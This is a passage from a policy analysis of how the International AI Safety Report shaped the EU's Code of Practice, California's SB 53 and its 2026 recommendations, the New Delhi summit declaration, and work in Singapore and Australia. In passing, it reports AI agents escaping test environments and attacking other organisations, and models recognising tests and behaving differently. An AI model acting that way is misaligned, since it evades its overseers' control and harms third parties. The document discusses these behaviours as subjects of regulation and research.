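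Large-scale discrimination disappeared from the list during drafting. The first draft had six risks, including illegal discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The second draft kept discrimination and moved automated research under loss of human oversight. In the final chapter, discrimination is only one of many examples for companies to consult when they look for further risks, along with privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. Unlike with cyberattacks, a company therefore has some freedom to conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model.

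The second edition of the International AI Safety Report made a similar cut seven months later, dropping its section on bias. Any influence here would have run from the Code to the report, but more probably, people working on the most advanced models came to the same view of what to concentrate on.

### One citation, later removed

The drafts of the Code name the report once, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024. According to that draft, one consideration in choosing the systemic risks was whether "major international frameworks and guidance" sufficiently recognised a risk. The draft gives four examples: the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the interim International Scientific Report, an interim report by a UN advisory body, and an OECD paper.

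This counts as citing the report for a finding, but only weakly, because the drafters used it to show that a risk was widely recognised, not as evidence of its size. The test also can't have had much influence on which risks they chose, because the interim report covered bias, jobs and copyright too.

The final chapter contains neither the test nor the citation. It says only that "international approaches" were taken into account, and it refers to the Act. The first full edition had been out for more than five months, so a better version was available to cite than the one named in December.

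The removal probably wasn't a judgement on the report. The AI Office had noted in the second draft that some of these considerations, and the list itself, might fit better in its own guidelines. Grounding a legal text's list in the law also makes sense, because the law changes less often than a scientific review. Still, the drafters had no general rule against naming outside work, since they mention a report by RAND, an American research organisation, as an example of guidance on protecting models from theft.

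There are still two ways the chapter could lead companies to use the report. Companies must gather general information about each risk, and the suggested methods include literature reviews, which could cover the report. They must also consider relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the network of AI safety institutes. If the AI Office endorsed the International AI Safety Report for the same purpose, companies that signed the chapter would have to take it into account.

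### The people who worked on both

The connection between the two texts is stronger in their personnel than in their wording. At least four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs had worked on the report's first full edition:

- Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, also chaired the Code's working group on technical safeguards.
- Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the report, was a vice-chair of the same group.
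- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a senior adviser to the report, chaired the group on companies' internal governance.
- Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's writers, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, so he did not lead work on the safety chapter.

Much of the work on the Code and the first full edition of the report overlapped. Drafting of the Code began in October 2024, and the first draft appeared in November. Writing on the report ended on 5 December, and the second draft of the Code followed two weeks later.

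This makes the report's influence very hard to isolate. Suppose Bengio told his working group that safeguards often fail when users attack them persistently. He could have been drawing on the report, a view he had held for years, or a paper he had read that week for both projects. The Code would look the same in each case. It might look the same even if governments had never asked for the report, because the Commission could have appointed Bengio anyway and he would have known most of the research.

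Commissioning a report can also influence policy by training people. Those who spend a year reviewing the evidence on AI risk take that knowledge to their next job, and this influence doesn't appear in citations. It is close to what Weiss called conceptual use. This may have been the report's most important effect in Europe, though nobody has shown that it happened.

Better evidence of a direct link between the report and the code may exist. One example would be a provision that first appears in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, and relies on research new to the January edition of the report. Minutes of the working groups could also show a link. The drafters received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, and some respondents may have cited the report when asking for changes.

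One statement suggests that the report had not met the Commission's needs. The leaders of the safety working groups, including Bengio, issued it when the Code came out, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints it. They wrote that at the AI Office it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development". They asked for a foresight unit with strong technical staff and for 100 people in the AI safety unit. They didn't mention the report, although it covers that frontier and the EU had a seat on its panel. An official can't learn from a review of published research what a model released last week means for an open case.

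### The objections, and the Commission's answer

The objection most relevant to the report came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, the company argued that work on the draft's categories would leave too few resources for risks "more grounded in recent evidence". The report partly supports this argument, since it treats bias and abusive imagery as established harms and loss of control as disputed. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because evidence that AI is used in real attacks has grown since then. Other critics thought the drafters shouldn't rank risks at all, because a ranking could make the protection of fundamental rights look optional.

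Meta refused to sign the final Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. This objection concerns the Code's legal basis, so a company could hold it and still accept everything in the report. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the part of the Code closest to the report, and called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code.

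Others objected to the timetable. That same month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. Mistral's chief executive was among them, weeks before his company signed the Code. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, had already called for a pause because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission replied that there would be no pause or grace period. It told companies they could stay out of the Code but would have to prove compliance by other means and might face more requests for information.

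The Code's drafters had assumed that the rules on systemic risk would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In their statement, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, which would extend rules meant for the most advanced models to companies whose models were well behind. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure.

### What the EU delayed, withdrew and kept

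The Commission kept to its refusal for only part of the Act. It had also started cutting back its plans before the Code was finished. On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, it announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume in some cases that the system had caused the damage. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Victims can still sue under the EU's revised law on defective products, which covers software but not every kind of harm.

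The larger change was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education or built into products such as medical devices.

| Rule | What happened to it | Related subject in the report |
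|---|---|---|
| Duties for models with systemic risk | In application since 2 August 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Power to enforce those duties | In force since 2 August 2026 for new models; a year later for models already on the market | The same |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Bias, unreliable answers |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Unreliable answers |
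| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Added, from 2 December 2026 | Fake content, abuse material |
| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | None directly |

The EU postponed its rules on bias and unreliability, which the report's first edition treats as established, but kept its rules on loss of control, the subject on which experts disagree most. A government that ranked risks by strength of evidence would have done the reverse. The exception is the ban on abusive imagery, a harm the report considers settled, which the EU adopted in the same law that delayed the rules on bias and unreliability.

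Practical reasons explain the pattern better than any view of the science. The high-risk rules affect a very large number of businesses and depend on technical standards that were late. Delaying the systemic-risk rules would have relieved few European firms, because those rules affect only a handful of companies, most of them American. The Code was also ready to use. People who worked on both the report and the Code may have helped to protect these rules by producing a workable Code before the duties began to apply, whether or not anyone in Brussels was reading the report.

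The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's AISI, which inspects many of the same models, has none of these powers.

The companies that signed the Code meet in a taskforce the Commission runs. At its third meeting, they discussed how to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of capability, including by combining different companies' estimates, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast would be useful, but it would draw on the companies with the most at stake, and the International AI Safety Report describes a much wider range of opinion.

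The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. These reports should provide some of the systematic data on AI harms that Bengio and colleagues found lacking in February 2026. But they go to the AI Office and national authorities, and the Code does not require companies to publish them. The team writing the next International AI Safety Report can use them only if the authorities or the companies make them public.

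## California and other US states

California used the International AI Safety Report eight months before the federal government declined to be named in the second edition. State officials turned to it because Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for evidence. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. In his veto letter, quoted in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025), Newsom accepted that California might need its own law, provided it was "based on empirical evidence and science".

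He asked three scholars to lead the work: Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes Li as a prominent opponent of SB 1047.

### What the California Report took from the International AI Safety Report

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. It names the International AI Safety Report eleven times in the text and once in a footnote. They write that they "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report to describe the current state of AI.

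The California Report on Frontier AI Policy draws on the International AI Safety Report for its definition of artificial general intelligence, its account of what models could and couldn't do in early 2025, and the finding that experts disagree about how fast capabilities will advance. It also adopts the Safety Report's three categories of risk and its division between established harms and emerging risks. It gets one detail wrong, stating that some experts expect society-wide harm from the emerging risks "within the next few months", whereas the first full edition of the Safety Report says a few years.

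The evidence dilemma mattered most. Bommasani and colleagues quote it at length and conclude, as Bengio's team had not, that governments lacking the evidence to choose between acting and waiting can start with laws that produce evidence. They can do this by making developers disclose their safety practices, protecting outside researchers who test models, and collecting reports of incidents. Such laws impose relatively little burden if the danger proves small and give earlier warning if it proves large.

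This is the clearest citation for a finding in any of the cases so far, because a policy argument depends on it. But the scholars wrote in their own capacity, so the citation can't be attributed to the state government.

All eleven mentions are in the introductory chapter. The recommendations in later chapters are based on other material, especially the history of industries that knew more about their products' dangers than they admitted. Tobacco companies had evidence that smoking was harmful but publicly emphasised doubt, and oil companies did the same with their own climate projections. Bommasani and colleagues say AI companies need not have the same motives, but conclude that outsiders should check developers' claims.

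The California Report on Frontier AI Policy was already using the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, then less than five months old, as a baseline for newer results. For the latest evidence on AI, it relied on more recent studies and companies' own documents, including a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

At least four people worked on both documents. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and Deborah Raji had helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Percy Liang and Dawn Song had been senior advisers to it. Bengio also reviewed the California draft. California's citations are therefore weaker evidence of the international report's reach than citations by outsiders would be. But shared contributors don't guarantee a citation. Bommasani had also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice,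 and its final safety chapter doesn't cite the international report.

### How the findings reached SB 53

Wiener turned the California Report's recommendations into SB 53, a narrower bill than the one Newsom had vetoed. An Assembly committee considered it on 16 July 2025. The staff analysis prepared for the committee, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025), also cites the International AI Safety Report by name for a finding, and quotes its passage on the evidence dilemma twice.

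Bennett presents the passage as a warning in response to critics who say the evidence is too thin to justify regulation. The passage is more balanced, since its first half is about the danger of acting too early, which is also the critics' concern. His summary of the risks closely follows the California Report's wording, so he probably took some of his account of the international report from there.

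In the same analysis, Wiener says the California Report emphasised growing evidence of severe harms such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Those words come from the sentence in which Bommasani and colleagues summarise the International AI Safety Report, which Wiener does not name. They called the evidence "unclear but growing", but Wiener left out "unclear".

The synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* still says that the bill seeks to implement the California Report but no longer mentions the International AI Safety Report.

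Newsom signed the bill that month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities
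- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

Every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on safety and report certain dangers. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

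SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

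These correspond to the report's sections on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The legislature chose the numbers itself. The July version had required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the report contains no figure that favours either threshold.

The lawmakers followed the California Report less closely in deciding which companies to regulate. The report had advised against using general measures of company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models, but SB 53 uses revenue. A small company with a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to publish a risk framework, though it must still report incidents.

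From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. These summaries may give Bengio's team the kind of incident data that the EU's Code does not make public.

### New York and Illinois

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) as similar to California's SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, published by the California Governor's Office in May 2026, claims that other states have modelled their laws on California's.

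California did not introduce the idea to either state, though it may have influenced the final wording. In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in both states were already considering bills to make frontier companies publish safety protocols for the most severe risks. Those bills also included annual third-party audits, which SB 53 does not require.

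The New York and Illinois laws resemble the report in that both address severe risks from frontier models. So far, this supports only a grade of "matching content". The grade would rise to "citation" if a sponsor's memo in New York or a committee analysis in Illinois quoted the report, as Bennett's analysis does in California.

### The case against state laws

The main objection to state regulation is that each state will write different rules. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so the model would have to satisfy every state's rules, and the strictest state could in effect set national policy. When the California Report appeared, Republicans in Congress were proposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. TIME reports that they feared fragmented rules would harm American competitiveness.

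Bommasani and colleagues accepted that a patchwork of state laws was a real drawback, but answered that states could align their requirements with one another and with those of other countries, so that a developer could meet several laws with the same work. Scott Singer, a lead writer, said in The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* that California could lead a "harmonization effort" among states. The legislature addressed the same worry within California through SB 53, which stops cities and counties from passing their own rules for frontier models.

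The scholars were also open to a federal law, provided it gave consumers "a comparable degree of protection". Their history of tobacco regulation explains the condition. From 1966, the first federal regulation of the industry required cigarette packs to carry a single mild warning, and weak federal rules of this kind blocked states that wanted to do more. A ban on state AI laws with no federal law in their place would give the public less protection than smokers had.

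California's law took effect despite the proposed ban. In June 2026, the frontier developer that wanted Congress to override the states proposed first turning several state laws into federal law, which better addressed the scholars' condition.

The other common complaint is about cost, particularly for smaller firms. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Between July and September 2025, lawmakers raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped independent audits, which a committee had added in July because the California Report recommended third-party assessment.

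These changes largely meet the objection about start-ups. They also leave the heaviest duties on incumbents, the opposite of the effect Kratsios warned about. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill. But to reach the compromise, lawmakers gave up some of the independent evidence the law was supposed to produce.

Stein and Harris criticized the California Report for saying almost nothing about liability. They compared Newsom's decision to commission it to the "deny and delay playbook" of the tobacco and oil industries. Harris had reviewed the draft.

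The comparison understates the report's effect on transparency, since three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which was based on the report. The two critics were right to expect little on liability. The law lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its reporting duties.

### The second California report, November 2026

After several incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend stronger laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. It is almost certainly the "California AI Report" that the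 newsletter thezvi called "excellent" in early December.

The agency proposes to restore several provisions that lawmakers removed from SB 53, usually in a stronger form.

| Subject | SB 53 in July 2025, with the committee's amendments | SB 53 in force | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Yearly audits from 2030 | Developers describe how they use third parties | Licensed verifiers test models during training, development and deployment |
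| Shutting down a model | Developers disclose whether they can | No specific duty | Developers prove they can; the state can order it in an emergency |
| Loss-of-control incidents to report | Those causing death, injury or financial or property damage | Those causing death or injury | A wider range of incidents |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Contractors and former employees as well |

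The third row shows how the 2025 compromise narrowed the reporting requirements. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may do expensive damage without injuring anyone. The July version would have covered such a loss of control, but under the final law the developer may not have to report it.

The agency also wants the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state might assign auditors to companies, because auditors chosen by the companies have a reason to please them. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger.

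The California recommendations address self-improvement, which the second International AI Safety Report had discussed in February. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the 2025 edition, was also one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations.

The governor's announcement, printed in Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), does not mention the international report. In it, the governor justifies the proposals by citing the recent incidents, which happened after Bengio's team had finished the 2026 edition. The incidents explain the timing of the proposals better than the edition does. Only a citation in the agency's own text would show that its staff had also drawn on the edition.

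The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, a few weeks after Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. During his campaign, Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, backed public funding for the state's planned AI computing cluster. The agency now proposes to fund the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

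## The New Delhi summit and governments that stayed with the report

Bengio's team published the second edition about two weeks before governments met in New Delhi for India's AI Impact Summit. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), promised that the findings would inform discussions there, as Chappaz had also promised before the Paris summit.

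India and 28 other countries each still had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, but that doesn't show whether any of them used the report's contents.

### The Indian minister's foreword

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, titled his foreword "Enabling equitable access to AI for all". He described safety and security as "critical priorities" and highlighted some of the methods the report covers, including "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what will trigger precautions. He wanted governments to fill the gaps in evidence "alongside innovation".

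He then wrote that for India and the Global South, roughly the world's poorer countries, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to institutions that are ready for it. He also called "fair access to compute and data" essential. He didn't explain how access relates to safety, but there is a reasonable case that it does. A government without much computing power can't test a large model itself, so it has to trust the developer's tests, which may not cover the languages its citizens speak.

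Wider access would not reduce the danger from a model that can help someone plan a biological attack, and it would put that model in more hands. Vaishnaw also asked for "responsible openness" of AI models. Much depends on what "responsible" means, because Bengio's team warns in the same edition that developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, after its release.

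The edition Vaishnaw was introducing said little about access beyond figures on how unevenly people use AI, because it no longer covered the global divide in AI research. He also wrote that the new edition reviews the "concentration of power", but the table of contents in Bengio and colleagues has no section on this and lists only labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. His agenda fits the 2025 edition better than the one he praised.

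He restated several findings accurately, which Narayan did not try to do in the British foreword. But the Indian government based no decision on them, so his foreword is still a ceremonial mention.

### The session with Bengio and Teo

Bengio discussed the report on 20 February in an hour-long session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, was the only minister on the panel. The other panellists were Alondra Nelson and Adam Beaumont, AISI's director, and Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland moderated. Most of the participants had helped to produce the report. Nelson and Tiedrich had been senior advisers to it, and Beaumont's institute hosts its secretariat.

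When Tiedrich asked Bengio what had changed most since 2025, he chose AI agents. A person using a chatbot reads each answer before acting on it, but an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so people oversee it less. Agents had also begun to interact with one another, and Bengio found the early signs "a bit concerning". He wanted the public to stop waiting for a single moment when AI reaches human level. A system can be very weak at some tasks and already dangerous at others, so evaluators must assess each capability separately.

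Beaumont was watching cyber security most closely. He praised the report's account of how AI helps at different stages of an attack and said that AISI was not yet seeing fully autonomous operations. But when Tiedrich asked about his priorities in light of the report, he mostly described the institute's own testing and research.

Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, explained Singapore's interest by comparing AI with aviation. Singapore makes no aircraft, but it can't run a busy airport without caring how other countries build and maintain their planes.

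One of her two examples of action was a law Singapore had passed the year before, which requires online services to remove harmful images once someone notifies them. She mentioned it in response to Bengio's remarks about AI-generated images of women and children. The law matches the report, but it came before the second edition, and she did not credit the first edition for it.

Her other example comes closer to using the report, because she cited it for a finding, although she announced no rule. She referred to its findings on AI and cyber security, added that attackers can also target AI systems themselves, and said the government therefore wanted to be careful about how much freedom it gave AI agents in its own work.

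Teo also warned that a badly aimed requirement could both slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" that the government had protected them. The report's evidence dilemma contains a milder version of this point. She did not conclude that governments should leave safety to users. A family buying a sofa relies on the maker's tests, she said, and people who use AI are in no position to run their own. She left open which requirements should be compulsory and where industry schemes, such as insurance, might work better.

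For Southeast Asia, Teo wanted to start with "near and present dangers". Almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images. If the conversation felt too theoretical, she said, they would lose interest before they had built any cooperation. Her argument about salience, in Cash's sense, conflicts only partly with the second edition's focus on frontier AI, because Bengio's team kept the sections on abusive content and cyberattacks, the two subjects Teo chose.

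Bengio himself seemed to think that something was missing between the report and political decisions. He proposed that scientists, including economists and social scientists, set out policy options, among them doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each, without recommending any. The California report had done something similar a year earlier, though it did recommend a course. Bengio's idea would make the science easier for ministers to use, but it would also be risky, because whoever draws up a list of "reasonable" options has already excluded some, and governments that dislike the list could accuse the scientists of making policy. It might be safer for a separate body to write the list than for the report's own team to do it.

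Nelson hoped the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines". She thought the next step was guardrails and regulation, but this was her view, not a finding of the report.

The session gave the report a clearer place than it had in Paris. AI Safety Asia (2026), a non-profit, says it convened a discussion marking the report's launch, which may have been the same session. Teo also joined Malaysia's digital minister and the head of the OECD in a separate ministerial discussion of international coordination, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The Indian government's account of that event, *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, stressed that developing economies should help to write the standards and not "remain rule-takers".

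AI Safety Connect, which organised the coordination event, was still unhappy with the summit. "The word safety keeps missing from the title," its co-founder Cyrus Hodes said in Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation risks*. He feared it was missing from the agenda as well.

### What the declaration says

Hodes's complaint applies to the leaders' declaration. The full text, which appears in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it does not name the International AI Safety Report.

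| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Not named | Not named |
| Other international work | A long list, plus the planned UN scientific panel | None named, apart from the summit's own projects |
| Earlier summits | Signatories "commend" Bletchley and Seoul | Not mentioned |
| Dangers | False or manipulated information | None, apart from AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources |
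| Endorsements | 60 | 91 by 24 February |
| Britain and the United States | Neither | Both |

The signatories organized their text by seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under most themes, they praise a benefit of AI and then "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary project, such as a charter on sharing AI resources or a playbook on training workers.

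The theme closest to the report is "Secure and Trusted AI", under which the signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust". They recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". They don't say what the security is meant to protect against. Like the Paris signatories, they don't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they also leave out disinformation, which the Paris statement mentioned.

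In the same paragraph, the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This was a natural place to mention the report, a review of those aspects that over 100 experts had published 16 days earlier. Still, the omission is less pointed than the one in Paris, because the signatories in New Delhi named no outside work.

Nothing said at the summit shaped this text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that EU officials circulated among member states on 10 February. It matches the final version except for small corrections and the list of countries, which the draft lacks. Negotiators had at most a week between the report's publication and this draft. The draft is marked "revised", so there was an earlier one. If the earlier draft mentioned safety or the report and this one does not, comparing the two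 would show that someone asked for the change.

### Who endorsed it

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) includes it among the endorsers, along with China, Britain and Russia, and the list on the Indian embassy's website also includes the US. As the summit was ending, Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, had written that the US "apparently" would not endorse the declaration, which was a sensible guess because Kratsios had just rejected global governance of AI.

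The published totals differ because countries kept joining. The Week reported 88 on 21 February. The embassy lists 89: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it probably dates from between the two announcements.

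The American signature is consistent with Kratsios's speech. The text creates no regulator and sets no rules, its guidelines and principles are described as voluntary and non-binding, and its preamble promises respect for "national sovereignty", so a government that rejects global governance gives up nothing by endorsing it. Broad agreement is also easier to reach when a text doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything, and the signatories included Israel, Iran, Russia and Ukraine. Vaishnaw told reporters that there was already "huge consensus" and that he was only trying to maximise the number of signatures.

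Of the 29 countries with a nominee on the report's panel, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list of countries that endorsed the summit text, which does not mention the report. The United States left the report but endorsed the same text. Neither endorsing the text nor having a nominee on the panel reliably shows what a government thinks of the evidence.

### Whether India left safety behind

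India's defenders dispute the idea that the host abandoned safety. After the summit, the Carnegie Endowment devoted a podcast episode to rebutting it, with Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras as the guest. Ravindran is India's nominee on the report's panel and co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so he was unusually well placed to bring the report's findings to the summit.

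The working group developed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for building and testing AI. IndiaAI's *Outcome resources* also lists a guidance note on AI governance, a document on child safety, and a set of "Frontier AI Impact Commitments".

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes one summit commitment, to build datasets and benchmarks for evaluating AI in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. This matches a need Bengio had drawn from the report, as Tiedrich noted, for evaluators to adapt their tests to different cultures. It also makes Vaishnaw's link between inclusion and safety somewhat more concrete, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But the stated aim was better performance for diverse populations, and a benchmark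 built for that purpose won't necessarily detect dangerous capabilities.

The critics are right about the declaration, but work on safety did continue alongside it, as its defenders say. That work was voluntary, and leaders who read only the declaration would not have learned what harms the work was meant to prevent.

India made a similar choice of subjects in its domestic guidelines. The IT ministry (MeitY) published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025, three months before the report's second edition. Ravindran headed the drafting committee, according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, lists bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of the risks the guidelines address. Bias is one of the subjects the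 report's second edition left out.

One of the guidelines' principles is "Innovation over Restraint". Another, according to a Press Information Bureau background paper, is that people should keep "meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible". This is close to the report's concern with loss of control, but it is also an ordinary principle of good administration that Indian officials could have arrived at without the report. Ravindran's two roles make the report's influence on the guidelines plausible but hard to demonstrate, as Bengio's did with the EU's Code of Practice.

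### Singapore, which built on the contents

In July 2025, the membership list for Bengio and colleagues showed Denise Wong of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, as the country's nominee. IMDA also helps run the project that relies most openly on the report.

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities grew out of a scientific meeting in Singapore that April. A second meeting followed in May 2026, and an updated edition in July. In the updated edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the Consensus an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews what researchers know, and the Consensus lists what they should study next.

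They drew their research proposals from the report and other recent lists of priorities. They adopted the report's definition of general-purpose AI and modelled their structure on the 2025 edition's idea of several layers of defence, in which another safeguard may hold if one fails.

They cite the 2026 edition's finding on models that recognise tests and behave differently. In response, they propose work on removing the cues that reveal a test, designing tests that are harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during tests.

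The 2025 Consensus had three areas of research: assessing risk, developing safer systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, making society more resilient, which includes fixing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and sharing incident reports. The stated reason is that misuse and malfunctions had kept growing, so prevention was not enough. The report had added material on resilience in February, but the new incidents alone may have been reason enough.

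On some points the Consensus goes further than the report. It states that a major biological attack with help from AI "may be possible within months or years", whereas the second edition of the report said only that developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The Consensus had five more months of evidence, including the arrival of Claude Mythos. Even so, an official who treated the Consensus as a summary of the report would overstate what the larger group of experts had agreed.

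A companion text deals with AI agents, the change Bengio had singled out in New Delhi. It sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should be able to trace its actions to an identity and interrupt it. For each, the text compares what companies do with existing rules and guidance from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

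More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of India's IT ministry, the EU's AI Office, and the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety or security institutes. No contributor is listed with a US government affiliation, though people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft took part.

Singapore's use of the report counts as citing it for a finding, and it is more thorough than anything the larger governments organised. But Bengio sat on the Consensus's steering committee, and two of its three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on the report's 2026 edition, so many of the citations came from people involved in the report. The Consensus also calls itself a scientific agreement on research priorities and "not a policy document". Four of the seven members of its secretariat were IMDA staff, but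 it does not bind companies in Singapore. Its most likely effect is on which research gets funded. Teo said in New Delhi that Singapore had already set aside funds for research on responsible AI under its national plan.

### Australia, which summarised them

Australia filled its vacant seat on the panel some time after July 2025. The Australian government's page introducing the second edition is a ceremonial mention.

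The page sorts AI's harms into the report's three categories and gives an example of each: cyberattacks for misuse, risks to the labour market for systemic risks, and misleading information for malfunctions. The report's chapter on malfunctions covers reliability and loss of control, and the officials took their example from reliability, the less alarming part. The page mentions neither loss of control nor biological weapons. Those two risks are among the main reasons Bengio's team narrowed the edition's focus, so an Australian who read only this page would miss much of what distinguishes the edition from other reviews of AI.

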